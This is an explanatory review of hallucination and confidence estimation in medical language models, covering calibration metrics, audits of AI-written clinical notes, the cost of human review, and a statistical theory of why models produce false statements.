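# Hallucination and confidence estimation in language models used in medicine

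## What hallucination, confidence and calibration mean

Large language models are programs that write text. Doctors and biomedical researchers use them to summarise records and papers, draft notes and answer questions about diagnosis and treatment. The models write fluently whether or not the content is true, so a reader can't tell from the wording alone that a dose is wrong. Researchers call these plausible false statements hallucinations. Much research therefore goes into confidence estimation, which means estimating the probability that each answer is correct. These estimates can also be wrong, and many of the field's terms describe ways to check them.

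### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, so an allergy in the first line of a record can change the last line of the summary. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers on different runs. In *The Clinicians' Guide to Large Language Models*, Roustan and Bastardot (2025) tell doctors that each token depends only on the previous one, which is wrong for current models. They are right, however, that the calculation is designed to produce a probable next token and that factual accuracy is at best a by-product.

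The first training stage is pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which is not yet an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued the document with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

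Post-training is everything developers do after that to turn the base model into an assistant. It is standard practice. Anthropic (2026), for example, describes Claude Sonnet 5.5 as pretrained on large datasets and then substantially post-trained. Developers usually begin with examples of instructions and good responses. Many also use reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result.

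In Lambert's account, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes between these two. People compare several of the model's responses to one prompt and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict which response people will prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Because this training rewards responses people prefer, it favors true ones only so far as the people comparing them notice and care about truth. Lambert describes this kind of training as largely a matter of style.

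### False to the source, false to the world

Suppose a model is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show how much the meaning of "hallucination" has come to vary between fields. A summarisation researcher might call the answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering might call it correct.

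Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she has stopped taking her blood pressure tablets. If a model's draft note of the consultation lists the tablets as current medication, it contradicts its source, which researchers call an intrinsic hallucination. If the note also includes "no family history of heart disease" when nobody raised the subject, that is an extrinsic hallucination. It can't be confirmed from the consultation, though it may be true.

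A note that leaves out the patient's allergy has an omission, even if every sentence in it is correct. One practical reason to count omissions separately from hallucinations is that checkers find them differently. A checker finds hallucinations by looking up each line of the note in the source, but finds omissions by going through the source and judging what belonged in the note.

Liu and colleagues try to unify the competing definitions. They argue that anyone who measures hallucination has to specify a reference for what counts as true, what the model could see of it, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. An output then contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. A claim can also be "unknown". If the consultation is the reference for the imagined note, the line about family history is most naturally unknown, so it would not count as a hallucination. It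 would count under the older rule from summarisation research, which includes any unsupported statement, true or not. The older rule seems better for clinical notes, because the next doctor will read that line as something a colleague asked about. A working definition of hallucination that covers both standards is a plausible statement that is false or that its source does not support.

The rule for conflicts matters most with retrieval, where the system fetches documents and gives them to the model before it answers. If the system fetches an outdated guideline and the model repeats it accurately, the answer is faithful to the source but factually wrong.

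Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, reviewed 21 publications, only five of them empirical, and found no consensus on the term "hallucination" or on how to measure it. They conclude that this disagreement makes it hard to compare studies or estimate how common hallucinations are. Some definitions are based on potential harm. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* quotes one that includes any misleading medical information that could damage clinical decisions. Under that definition, biased reasoning counts as hallucination even if every fact is correct.

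Other definitions are narrower. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* describes a subset of hallucinations called confabulations, which are wrong outputs that change between runs for no relevant reason. An error that the model repeats every time is not a confabulation. A hallucination rate in a medical paper is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how hallucinations were counted.

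### Three ways to get a confidence score

Token probability is the probability the model assigned to the tokens it wrote, usually averaged over the answer. Stated confidence is the phrase or number from 0 to 100 that the model gives when a user asks how certain its answer is. Sample agreement is the share of answers that agree when someone asks the model the same question repeatedly, often ten or more times.

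Token probability depends on wording as well as content. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that can name the capital of France as "Paris", as "It's Paris" or in a full sentence. The probability is split among these phrasings, so each can have a low probability even if the model would always name Paris. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter.

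A model's stated confidence is text generated by the same next-token process as its answer, and it is not guaranteed to track the other signals. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested five small open models from the Qwen2.5 family on factual and mathematical questions. Stated confidence had almost no correlation with sample agreement or with a signal read from the models' internal states (a pooled rank correlation of 0.09, where 1 would mean the same ordering). Sample agreement can expose only errors that vary between runs, so a model that gives the same wrong dose in all ten runs still gets the highest possible agreement score.

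### Calibration and its measures

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong. A score that is calibrated on one set may not be calibrated on another.

Medical statisticians encountered that problem long before language models. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a formula for estimating the risk of obstructed coronary arteries, developed on 5,677 patients at 18 centres. When applied to 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the formula overestimated risk in general, and its high and low predictions were too extreme. Refitting it to the Innsbruck patients improved the match between predicted and observed risk.

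The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. For example, a model gives 60 out of 100 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of those are right, so their accuracy is 0.8. The gap of 0.1, multiplied by the bin's weight of 0.6, adds 0.06 to the ECE. The model gives the other 40 answers a confidence of 0.6, and 24 are right, so their accuracy is also 0.6 and the bin adds 0. The ECE is therefore 0.06. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of 0.

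ECE depends somewhat on the number of bins. Ghosh and colleagues got an ECE of 0.050 for their internal-state signal with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten bins on the same data, so small differences in ECE between two methods deserve little weight.

A larger weakness of ECE is that a model can get a perfect score even if its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example is right 72 times in 100. Suppose another model is also right 72% of the time and reports 72% confidence on every answer. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is 0, which is better than the first model's. But its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this case as the reason for reporting a second measure alongside ECE.

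That second measure concerns discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its standard summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is the share of such bets one would win, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1.0 and chance gives 0.5.

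When every answer has 72% confidence, every pair of a right and a wrong answer is a tie, and the AUROC is 0.5. The worked example has 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones, which make 2,016 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 768 pairs and the lower in 288, and the remaining 960 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (768 + 480) / 2,016, or about 0.62, which means the confidence scores rank the answers weakly but better than chance.

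Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Someone who has the correct answers to enough test questions can find that answers given a confidence of 0.9 are right 80% of the time, and relabel 0.9 as 0.8. In the example, this lowers the ECE to 0 but leaves the AUROC at 0.62, because the answers stay in the same order of confidence. Relabelling also can't help separate right answers from wrong ones when a model reports 72% confidence every time.

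The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The worked example scores 0.198, compared with 0.202 for constant 72% confidence, because its better ranking slightly outweighs its worse calibration.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average result only by reporting its true probability. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the forecaster reports $q$, the average penalty is

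$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on the reported probability $q$, so the penalty is lowest at $q=p$. The unsquared distance lacks this property. If the true chance is 72%, a forecaster would receive an average penalty of 0.40 for reporting 72% but only 0.28 for reporting 100%, which rewards exaggeration. ECE is not a proper scoring rule either, because reporting a constant 72% brings it to 0 just as honest probabilities do.

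Some real confidence scores behave much like the constant forecaster. On 842 questions for which they had every signal, Ghosh and colleagues found an ECE of 0.033 for stated confidence, after recalibration, and 0.068 for sample agreement, which makes stated confidence the better signal by that measure. But stated confidence stayed close to the models' overall accuracy of 28%, and in nine of ten combinations of model and question set it never rose above 0.50. Sample agreement did about twice as well on resolution, the part of the Brier score that reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and it had the better Brier score overall (0.147 against 0.171). The models were small and the questions were not medical, so the size of these gaps may be different in a hospital.

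A model's uncertainty estimates can also separate right answers from wrong ones well but be poorly calibrated. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) tested ten open models on 1,810 exam questions from eleven clinical specialties, estimating uncertainty from the spread of ten sampled answers to each question. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, had the best AUROC, which measures this separation, but was among the worst calibrated.

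### Which of the two a hospital needs

Whether discrimination or calibration matters more depends on how the hospital will use the confidence scores. If staff can review 40 of every 100 answers, they need discrimination, meaning that errors are concentrated among the answers with the lowest confidence. In the worked example, the 40 answers with 0.6 confidence contain 16 of the 28 errors. Reviewers would find about 11 if they picked 40 answers at random, which is all they could do if every answer had the same 72% confidence. Only the order of the scores matters for this use. Abstention, in which the model declines to answer, for example by writing "I don't know", relies on the same ranking when the system withholds a fixed share of its least confident answers.

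Weighing risks requires calibration. Suppose a treatment is worth starting only if the suggested diagnosis has at least an 85% chance of being right. The answers labelled 0.9 meet that threshold, but only 80% of them are right, so a doctor who trusted the label would treat patients who should have had another test first. *Developing prediction models to estimate the risk of two survival outcomes*, a study of conventional risk models, makes a similar distinction, saying that calibration may matter more when doctors give a cheap drug such as a statin to everyone above a risk threshold, and discrimination may matter more when the number of operations is limited.

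Van Calster and colleagues show how poor calibration can affect treatment decisions. They compare two formulas for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which other researchers had tested on two million British patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776, so they discriminated about equally well. But QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

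## Counting invented statements in clinical notes and medical advice

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of such summaries. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) reported the lowest rate in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They describe their work as the largest manual evaluation of model-written clinical notes at the time, and they give enough detail to show how they calculated the rate.

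### An audit of 450 consultation notes

Asgari and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 write doctors' notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations in a public dataset. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, usually changing one thing at a time, such as the wording of the instructions to the model. The resulting 450 notes contained 12,999 sentences, and the transcripts contained 49,590.

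The team recruited 50 doctors as annotators and paid them £5 per note. Two doctors read each note and checked the transcript for evidence of every sentence in the note. If they found none, they labelled the sentence a hallucination. They then labelled as an omission every clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that was missing from the note. A senior clinician with over 20 years of experience settled disagreements.

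The notes contained 191 hallucinated sentences, or 1.47% of their sentences, and omitted 1,712 sentences, or 3.45% of those in the transcripts. The average note had 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions, so omissions were about nine times as common. The omission percentage is only a little over twice the hallucination percentage because a transcript is almost four times as long as a note.

Asgari and colleagues classed an error as "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and "minor" otherwise. They found that 84 of the hallucinations (44%) were major, compared with 286 of the omissions (16.7%), and concluded that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That is right for a single error picked at random, but misleading about the overall risk to a patient, because the notes contained more than three major omissions for every major hallucination.

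The team then graded the major errors with a method from medical device certification, which combines how likely an error is with how bad its consequences could be. Likelihood ran from "very low" (under 1%) to "very high" (over 90%), and consequences from a brief minor injury to the death of several patients. Other studies have since used the simpler two-grade scale. One of them, the Japanese hospital study *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, rated 10 of 19 hallucinations (53%) major, compared with 44% in the larger audit.

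Asgari and colleagues also sorted the hallucinations by type. Fabrications, meaning content with no basis in the transcript, made up 43%. Another 30% were negations, in which the note denies something clinically relevant, such as an allergy the patient has named. The rest mixed up unrelated topics or asserted a cause that nobody had mentioned. The team worried most about negations. These appeared mostly in the note's treatment plan, where a colleague who was not at the consultation can't tell which version is true.

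### How much the prompt changes the count

The table shows the errors that annotators found in four of the experiments, each with 25 notes.

| Version | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt (Experiment 3) | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Structured prompt with revised template and style rules (Experiment 8) | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Model lists facts first, then writes the note (Experiment 5) | 25 | 47 | 188 |
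| Output in fixed fields, final version (Experiment 11) | 2 | 0 | 54 |

The prompt in Experiment 3 included the statement "every decision you take is life or death". In Experiment 8, the researchers replaced it with practical rules: record important negative findings, keep quantities as stated, always document whether the patient has drug allergies, and write "unknown" when the transcript doesn't give the status of a problem. Errors fell after this change. For the notes with fixed fields, similar rules and limits on the headings cut major omissions from 61 in the first version to none in the last.

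Listing the facts before writing the note made every kind of error more common, and the team rejected this version. Its 54 hallucinations, major and minor, still count towards the published rate and make up 28% of all those in the study. The 18 experiments also include one in which clinicians wrote the notes and one that started from a note already containing errors. The published rate of 1.47% is therefore an average over very different set-ups, including some that nobody would use, and does not describe any one product.

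The improvements in omissions are too large to be luck. The fall in major hallucinations from four to one is much weaker evidence, because five errors would split at least that unevenly about three times in eight if the two prompts were equally good. The team also refined its prompts on the same transcripts it used to score them and then singled out the two best experiments, which tends to make the selected experiments look better than they are.

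All the authors worked for Tortus AI, a company whose product writes clinical notes, and the first prompts they tested came from that product. They disclose this in the paper and then declare no competing interests. The connection matters most in the annotation, because the company's senior clinicians reviewed the outside doctors' labels and two authors scored the harm. But the transcripts and prompts are public, so another group could repeat the work.

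Asgari and colleagues say their best versions make fewer errors than human note-takers. They base this on an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note, but different people did the counting in that study. In their own comparison, notes that clinicians wrote for the project had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

### Why other studies report 12%, 74% and 82%

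In August 2026 Bodanki and colleagues posted a preprint on a summarising tool inside the record software of a seven-hospital health system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises the results. The researchers split each summary into single facts and checked them with an automated detector, which flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts in 671 summaries, or about seven flagged facts per summary.

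That is eight times the rate in the GPT-4 audit, but the two studies used very different methods. The audit counted sentences, while the hospital study counted facts, of which a sentence may contain several. GPT-4 worked from one conversation of about 110 sentences, while the hospital tool had to draw on a patient's whole record and used on average only 5.8% of the available notes. Doctors judged every sentence in the audit, while the hospital study relied on a detector that doctors checked on only five summaries before it ran on 671. The detector agreed with the doctors on 96.95% of the 295 facts in those five summaries, which are very few to judge it by. Even if it is equally accurate elsewhere, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 15%, depending on whether its mistakes are mostly false alarms or mostly misses.

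The figures from radiology are much higher. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) showed 180 X-ray, CT and MRI images to seven image-reading models. Each model read each image twice, once without any patient details and once with the patient's age, sex and complaint, for a total of 2,520 readings. Two radiologists found that 1,875 of these readings (74.4%) described at least one finding that was not in the image. The rate was 81.4% without the patient's details and 67.4% with them.

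This count is of whole readings, so a reading with one invented finding counts the same as a reading with five. The task was also very hard for these models, which named the right diagnosis in only 17.3% of readings. They were given one image per case, whereas a radiologist would have the full set. The researchers used the models between December 2024 and March 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models. The paper mentions two later models that scored 75% and 76% on a radiology board examination, above the human average of 72.9%, though exam questions are more structured than open readings.

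The highest rate comes from experiments in which researchers insert a false detail into a question about a patient, such as a disease that does not exist, and see whether the model goes along with it. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, cite a study in which models produced detailed responses to such fabricated inputs in up to 82% of cases. This rate applies only to questions that contain a false detail. If one clinical question in a hundred contained one, and a model elaborated on 82% of those, fewer than 1% of its answers would have this problem. The result is still worrying for hospitals, because records do contain errors and a model that builds on them makes them harder to spot.

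Hallucination rates depend heavily on the unit counted. The notes in the GPT-4 audit averaged 29 sentences. If each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of being a hallucination, about 35% of notes and about 57% of pairs of notes would contain at least one. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the province tested AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, by giving every vendor the same two simulated recordings. Medical evaluators found fabricated content from 9 of the 20 vendors that the province went on to approve. Although 45% of vendors sounds much worse than 1.47% of sentences, the two rates could describe systems of about the same quality.

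The count also depends on whether a study includes statements that are unsupported but not false. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, a study of calls about heart attack patients, a model wrote that one patient had hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure. The doctors on the call had mentioned confusion and cirrhosis but not that diagnosis. The raters labelled such inferences as hallucinations because nobody had stated them, but did not report them as inaccurate.

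### Harm from medical advice

A hallucination rate also leaves out most of what can go wrong when a doctor asks a model what to do. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the potential harm directly. They took 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and had physicians make 1,000 variants by changing details. Across the cases, they listed 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a certain antibiotic. Specialists rated how far the benefit of each action outweighed its harm, and how severe the harm would be if a doctor wrongly took or omitted the action.

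The researchers then compared each system's advice with these ratings, focusing on 20 recent language models and four medical tools that use retrieval. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. If the worst system had the same mix, roughly 20 in 100 patients would be at risk of severe harm from missing actions and about 5 from wrong recommendations.

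Those wrong recommendations aren't necessarily hallucinations either. A model can recommend a real drug at the correct dose to a patient who should not have it, without saying anything false about the drug. And an invented detail would affect the score only if it changed the advice. Someone who chose between these systems by hallucination rate would therefore ignore most of the severe errors in the benchmark.

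For comparison, Wu and colleagues scored a hypothetical doctor who does nothing and found a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst system's advice was better than doing nothing, but this is a weak comparison because the doctors who wrote to the specialists would have done something. The retrieval tools made the fewest severe errors. A prompt that asked for complete recommendations improved the general models but made the retrieval tools worse. All the models did worse when physicians changed details that should not have affected the advice.

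Models from 2026 seem to hallucinate rarely on common patient questions. In *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, Cao, Liang and colleagues (2026) put 36 questions about a hip disease, in both English and Chinese, to six models, including ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Orthopaedic specialists checked the 432 responses against clinical guidelines and found hallucinations in eight (1.9%). The rate for a single model in one language ranged from zero to 5.6% (two of 36 responses).

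These numbers are too small to rank the models. Gemini had no hallucinations in 72 responses, but a model with a true rate of 4% would have none in 72 about one time in twenty. The questions also had answers in guidelines, and the models could search the web. Omissions were again more common than hallucinations. Twenty-four responses left out a minor point about safety, and none met the study's criteria for an unsafe response.

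### How rarely anyone counts

Most studies of medical language models do not report a hallucination rate. Adiniaev and colleagues reviewed the research on language models in Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment up to April 2026 and found 11 studies that met their criteria, only two of which quantified hallucinations. In one, clinicians found no fabricated answers among 60 responses to questions from caregivers. In the other, researchers had models extract memory test results from medical notes, and counted 3 invented scores from GPT-4 and 27 from Llama 2, an older open model. But they made their answer key by correcting GPT-4's output, which favours GPT-4.

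The other nine studies did not systematically check for factual errors, although some concerned treatment, where an invented drug interaction could change a prescription. None of the 11 tested a model in actual clinical use. Research on summarisation has similar gaps. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies, of which two tested the model on data from another institution and one analysed the risk to patients. In a survey by Kim and colleagues, which Heydari and Alavi summarise, 91.8% of physicians reported encountering AI hallucinations.

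Buyers don't always give accuracy much weight. When Ontario scored its AI scribe vendors, note accuracy was worth 20 of 530 points, or 4%, while a presence in the province was worth 30%. Ontario set no minimum for accuracy, so a vendor could score zero on it and still win approval. The approved vendors averaged 12 of the 20 points. Besides fabrications, the evaluators found that 12 of the 20 systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

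The Auditor General of Ontario recommended giving accuracy more weight and setting a minimum score. The procurement agency accepted the minimum score but rejected the change in weight, saying its mandatory and technical criteria together were appropriate. The test was also weak because vendors produced the notes on their own premises and merely attested that they had not edited them, so they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result.

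### The cost of checking everything

The usual response to such findings is that a human checks the output. CP24 (2026), a Toronto news channel, reported that Ontario's procurement minister, Stephen Crawford, responded to the audit by saying that doctors make the final decisions. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, considers the errors a manageable risk with human review and disciplined procurement. At the time of the audit, guidelines told Ontario's doctors to review the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had.

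Review works only if someone does it, and it takes time. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and spends six minutes writing each note, or two hours in total. If a model drafts the notes instead, with the length and error rates found in the GPT-4 audit, they contain about 580 sentences a day, including eight or nine hallucinations, about four of them major. The hallucinations aren't marked, so the doctor has to check every sentence. At ten seconds per sentence, that takes 97 minutes, so the model saves 23 minutes instead of two hours.

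Suppose the vendor then improves the prompt until there is one major hallucination in 25 notes, as in Experiment 8. The doctor now faces fewer than one a day, but still has to read all 580 sentences, which takes 97 minutes. Checking time depends on the amount of text and hardly at all on the number of errors. A lower error rate saves time only once it is low enough for the doctor to stop checking, and for errors that could change a treatment, it would have to be very low.

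This example is in some ways too harsh. A doctor who has just talked to the patient can check many sentences from memory in a second or two. But a doctor can't do this with a summary of a long hospital record they have never read. The summaries in the seven-hospital study had about 60 facts each, so a full check would take 20 minutes if each fact took 20 seconds to look up. Of the clinicians surveyed in that study, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little verification.

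Evidence from small trials in practice is consistent with the worked example. epocrates, a medical reference service, describes a test of MedAgentBrief, a tool that drafts hospital discharge summaries overnight. Made-up content was rare (2%), while missing information (25%) and factual mistakes (20%) were much more common. TechTarget, a trade news site, reports that physicians in what appears to be the same trial saved an average of 2.9 minutes per summary, which was not statistically significant, though more than 65% of the clinicians believed they had saved time. Neither report gives the time spent on checking, so the trial doesn't confirm the worked example.

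People also check less carefully when a draft reads well. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot on 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, but the senior doctors who then reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. Reviewers can also leave out good content. In a randomised study with 101 physicians, Wu and colleagues found that access to GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' treatment plans, but the physicians often left out valuable recommendations the model had made. Even with access to the model, they scored lower than many AI systems did alone.

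*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a Taiwanese team that used a model to organise patients' vital signs. The model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the record. The team tightened the prompt and required nurses to review and confirm every note, but still judged the remaining risk clinically unacceptable. They stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the measurements directly. They kept it for summarising radiology and examination reports, where it seemed more reliable.

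For most clinical text there is no such simple replacement, but readers can be told which statements to check. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, researchers found hallucination rates of 23% to 25% in summaries of reports on stroke procedures. Many of the hallucinations were about which side of the brain a blocked vessel was on. The researchers suggest giving each statement a confidence score and flagging or suppressing those below a threshold. In the worked example, if the scores discriminated well enough that the least confident tenth of the sentences contained nine-tenths of the hallucinations, the doctor could check those 58 sentences in about ten minutes and would miss about one major hallucination every three days.

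Such a score would not help find omissions, because a missing sentence can't be scored. At the rates in the GPT-4 audit, the doctor's 20 daily notes would also omit about 13 details that could change a diagnosis or treatment. To find them, the doctor would have to remember the consultations or read through about 2,200 sentences of transcript.

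## Why a model answers when it does not know

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. The prompt told the model to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

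The paper's theory is that pretraining makes a base model produce some errors even if every sentence in its training text is true, and that post-training then fails to remove many of them because the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

### From judging a statement to writing one

A model that reliably wrote correct birthdays could also be used to check a statement such as "Kalai was born on 3 July", because it would give true statements a high probability and false ones a low probability. Writing true statements is therefore at least as hard as recognizing them, and a model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones will also write false ones.

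To put a number on this, Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible statements into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. They assume that the training text contains no errors. They then imagine a test in which half the items come from the same source as the training text and half are errors picked at random. A judge built from the model accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The share of items this judge gets wrong is $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$, short for "is it valid", and $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model itself writes an error. For any base model,

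$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\cdot\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The fraction $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements the judge accepts and the share of real text those statements make up.

The proof adds up the judge's two kinds of mistake. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of all errors. Each of these has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model writes one of them at least 10% of the time. Suppose the judge also rejects valid statements that make up 30% of real text. If $\delta$ is zero, the model puts 30% of its probability on rejected statements. At most $|V|/|E|$ of that is on valid statements, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest is on errors, so when $|V|/|E|$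 is small, the model errs about 40% of the time in total. The factor of 2 arises because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test, which makes the judge's error rate the average of 10% and 30%, or 20%.

The bound is nearly exact for a birthday the model has never seen. Suppose the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365 and cannot decline to answer. Every date then falls below the judge's threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. It is correct about the false dates but wrong about the true one, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is one half. Because the judge accepts nothing, $\delta$ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, rounds to the same figure.

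Kalai and colleagues expect $\delta$ to be small after pretraining. If a model gave the accepted statements too little probability in total, raising their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, and pretraining tends to make such improvements. A small $\delta$ is a weaker kind of calibration than a low ECE, because it concerns a single threshold. The argument applies to any system that developers fit to the distribution of text, whether or not it writes one token at a time.

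### Facts that appear once

A model trained on enough sums can add numbers that were not in its training data, because addition follows a pattern. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so learning a thousand of them does not help a model predict another person's. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already analysed such arbitrary facts for models that generate text without a prompt. One of their examples is a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich, where and on which day.

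Both papers use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many arbitrary facts a model has missed. The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, divided by the total number of statements of such arbitrary facts, is called the singleton rate. If it is 20% for birthdays, then about 20% of new birthday statements from the same source will be about people whose birthdays the training text never gave. A calibrated base model has to guess those dates and is almost always wrong, so one should expect errors on at least about 20% of birthdays.

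The number of facts mentioned only once in the training data indicates how many other facts are missing from it altogether. A model could still memorise every fact that is mentioned once.

The full theorem holds with a probability of at least 99% and subtracts several corrections:

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here $\mathrm{sr}$ is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training statements, and $\min_c|E_c|$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any of the questions. With a million birthday statements, the term in $N$ is about 0.12, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%. With 10,000 statements, the term is 0.90, and the theorem no longer guarantees any minimum error rate. An estimate of 20% may still be about right for a small set of facts, but the theorem does not prove it. Kalai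 and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher bound.

Rarely reported drug interactions may behave somewhat like birthdays. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the training text has 100,000 statements about what happens when a patient takes two particular drugs together. Most concern familiar pairs, but 5,000 concern pairs that each appear only once, in a case report. The singleton rate is 5%, so about 5% of further such statements would concern pairs absent from the training text. If asked about one of these pairs, a base model would tend to produce a plausible effect with a plausible mechanism, because that is what text about drug interactions looks like.

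The true error rate in this example could be lower than 5%, because a model might correctly infer an interaction that nobody has reported, for example when the same liver enzyme breaks down both drugs. It could also be higher, because doctors are more likely to look up a rare pair than a familiar one. The rate also depends on how the question is worded. A guess is right much more often for "Do they interact?", which has only one wrong answer, than for "What happens if a patient takes both?", which has many.

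The theory is less able to explain invented references, a common complaint about medical answers. Kalai and Vempala note that a published article usually appears in many places, such as indexes and its authors' web pages. Its title is therefore not a singleton (a fact that appears only once in the training data), and they find no statistical reason for a model to get it wrong, but models still do. Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different wrong titles, each with a wrong year. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one cause, since a model has to store much more than titles.

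### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample, a program that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. A hospital could build a similar program for drug interactions that looks up a pair of drugs in a reference list and returns the entry, or replies that the pair is not listed.

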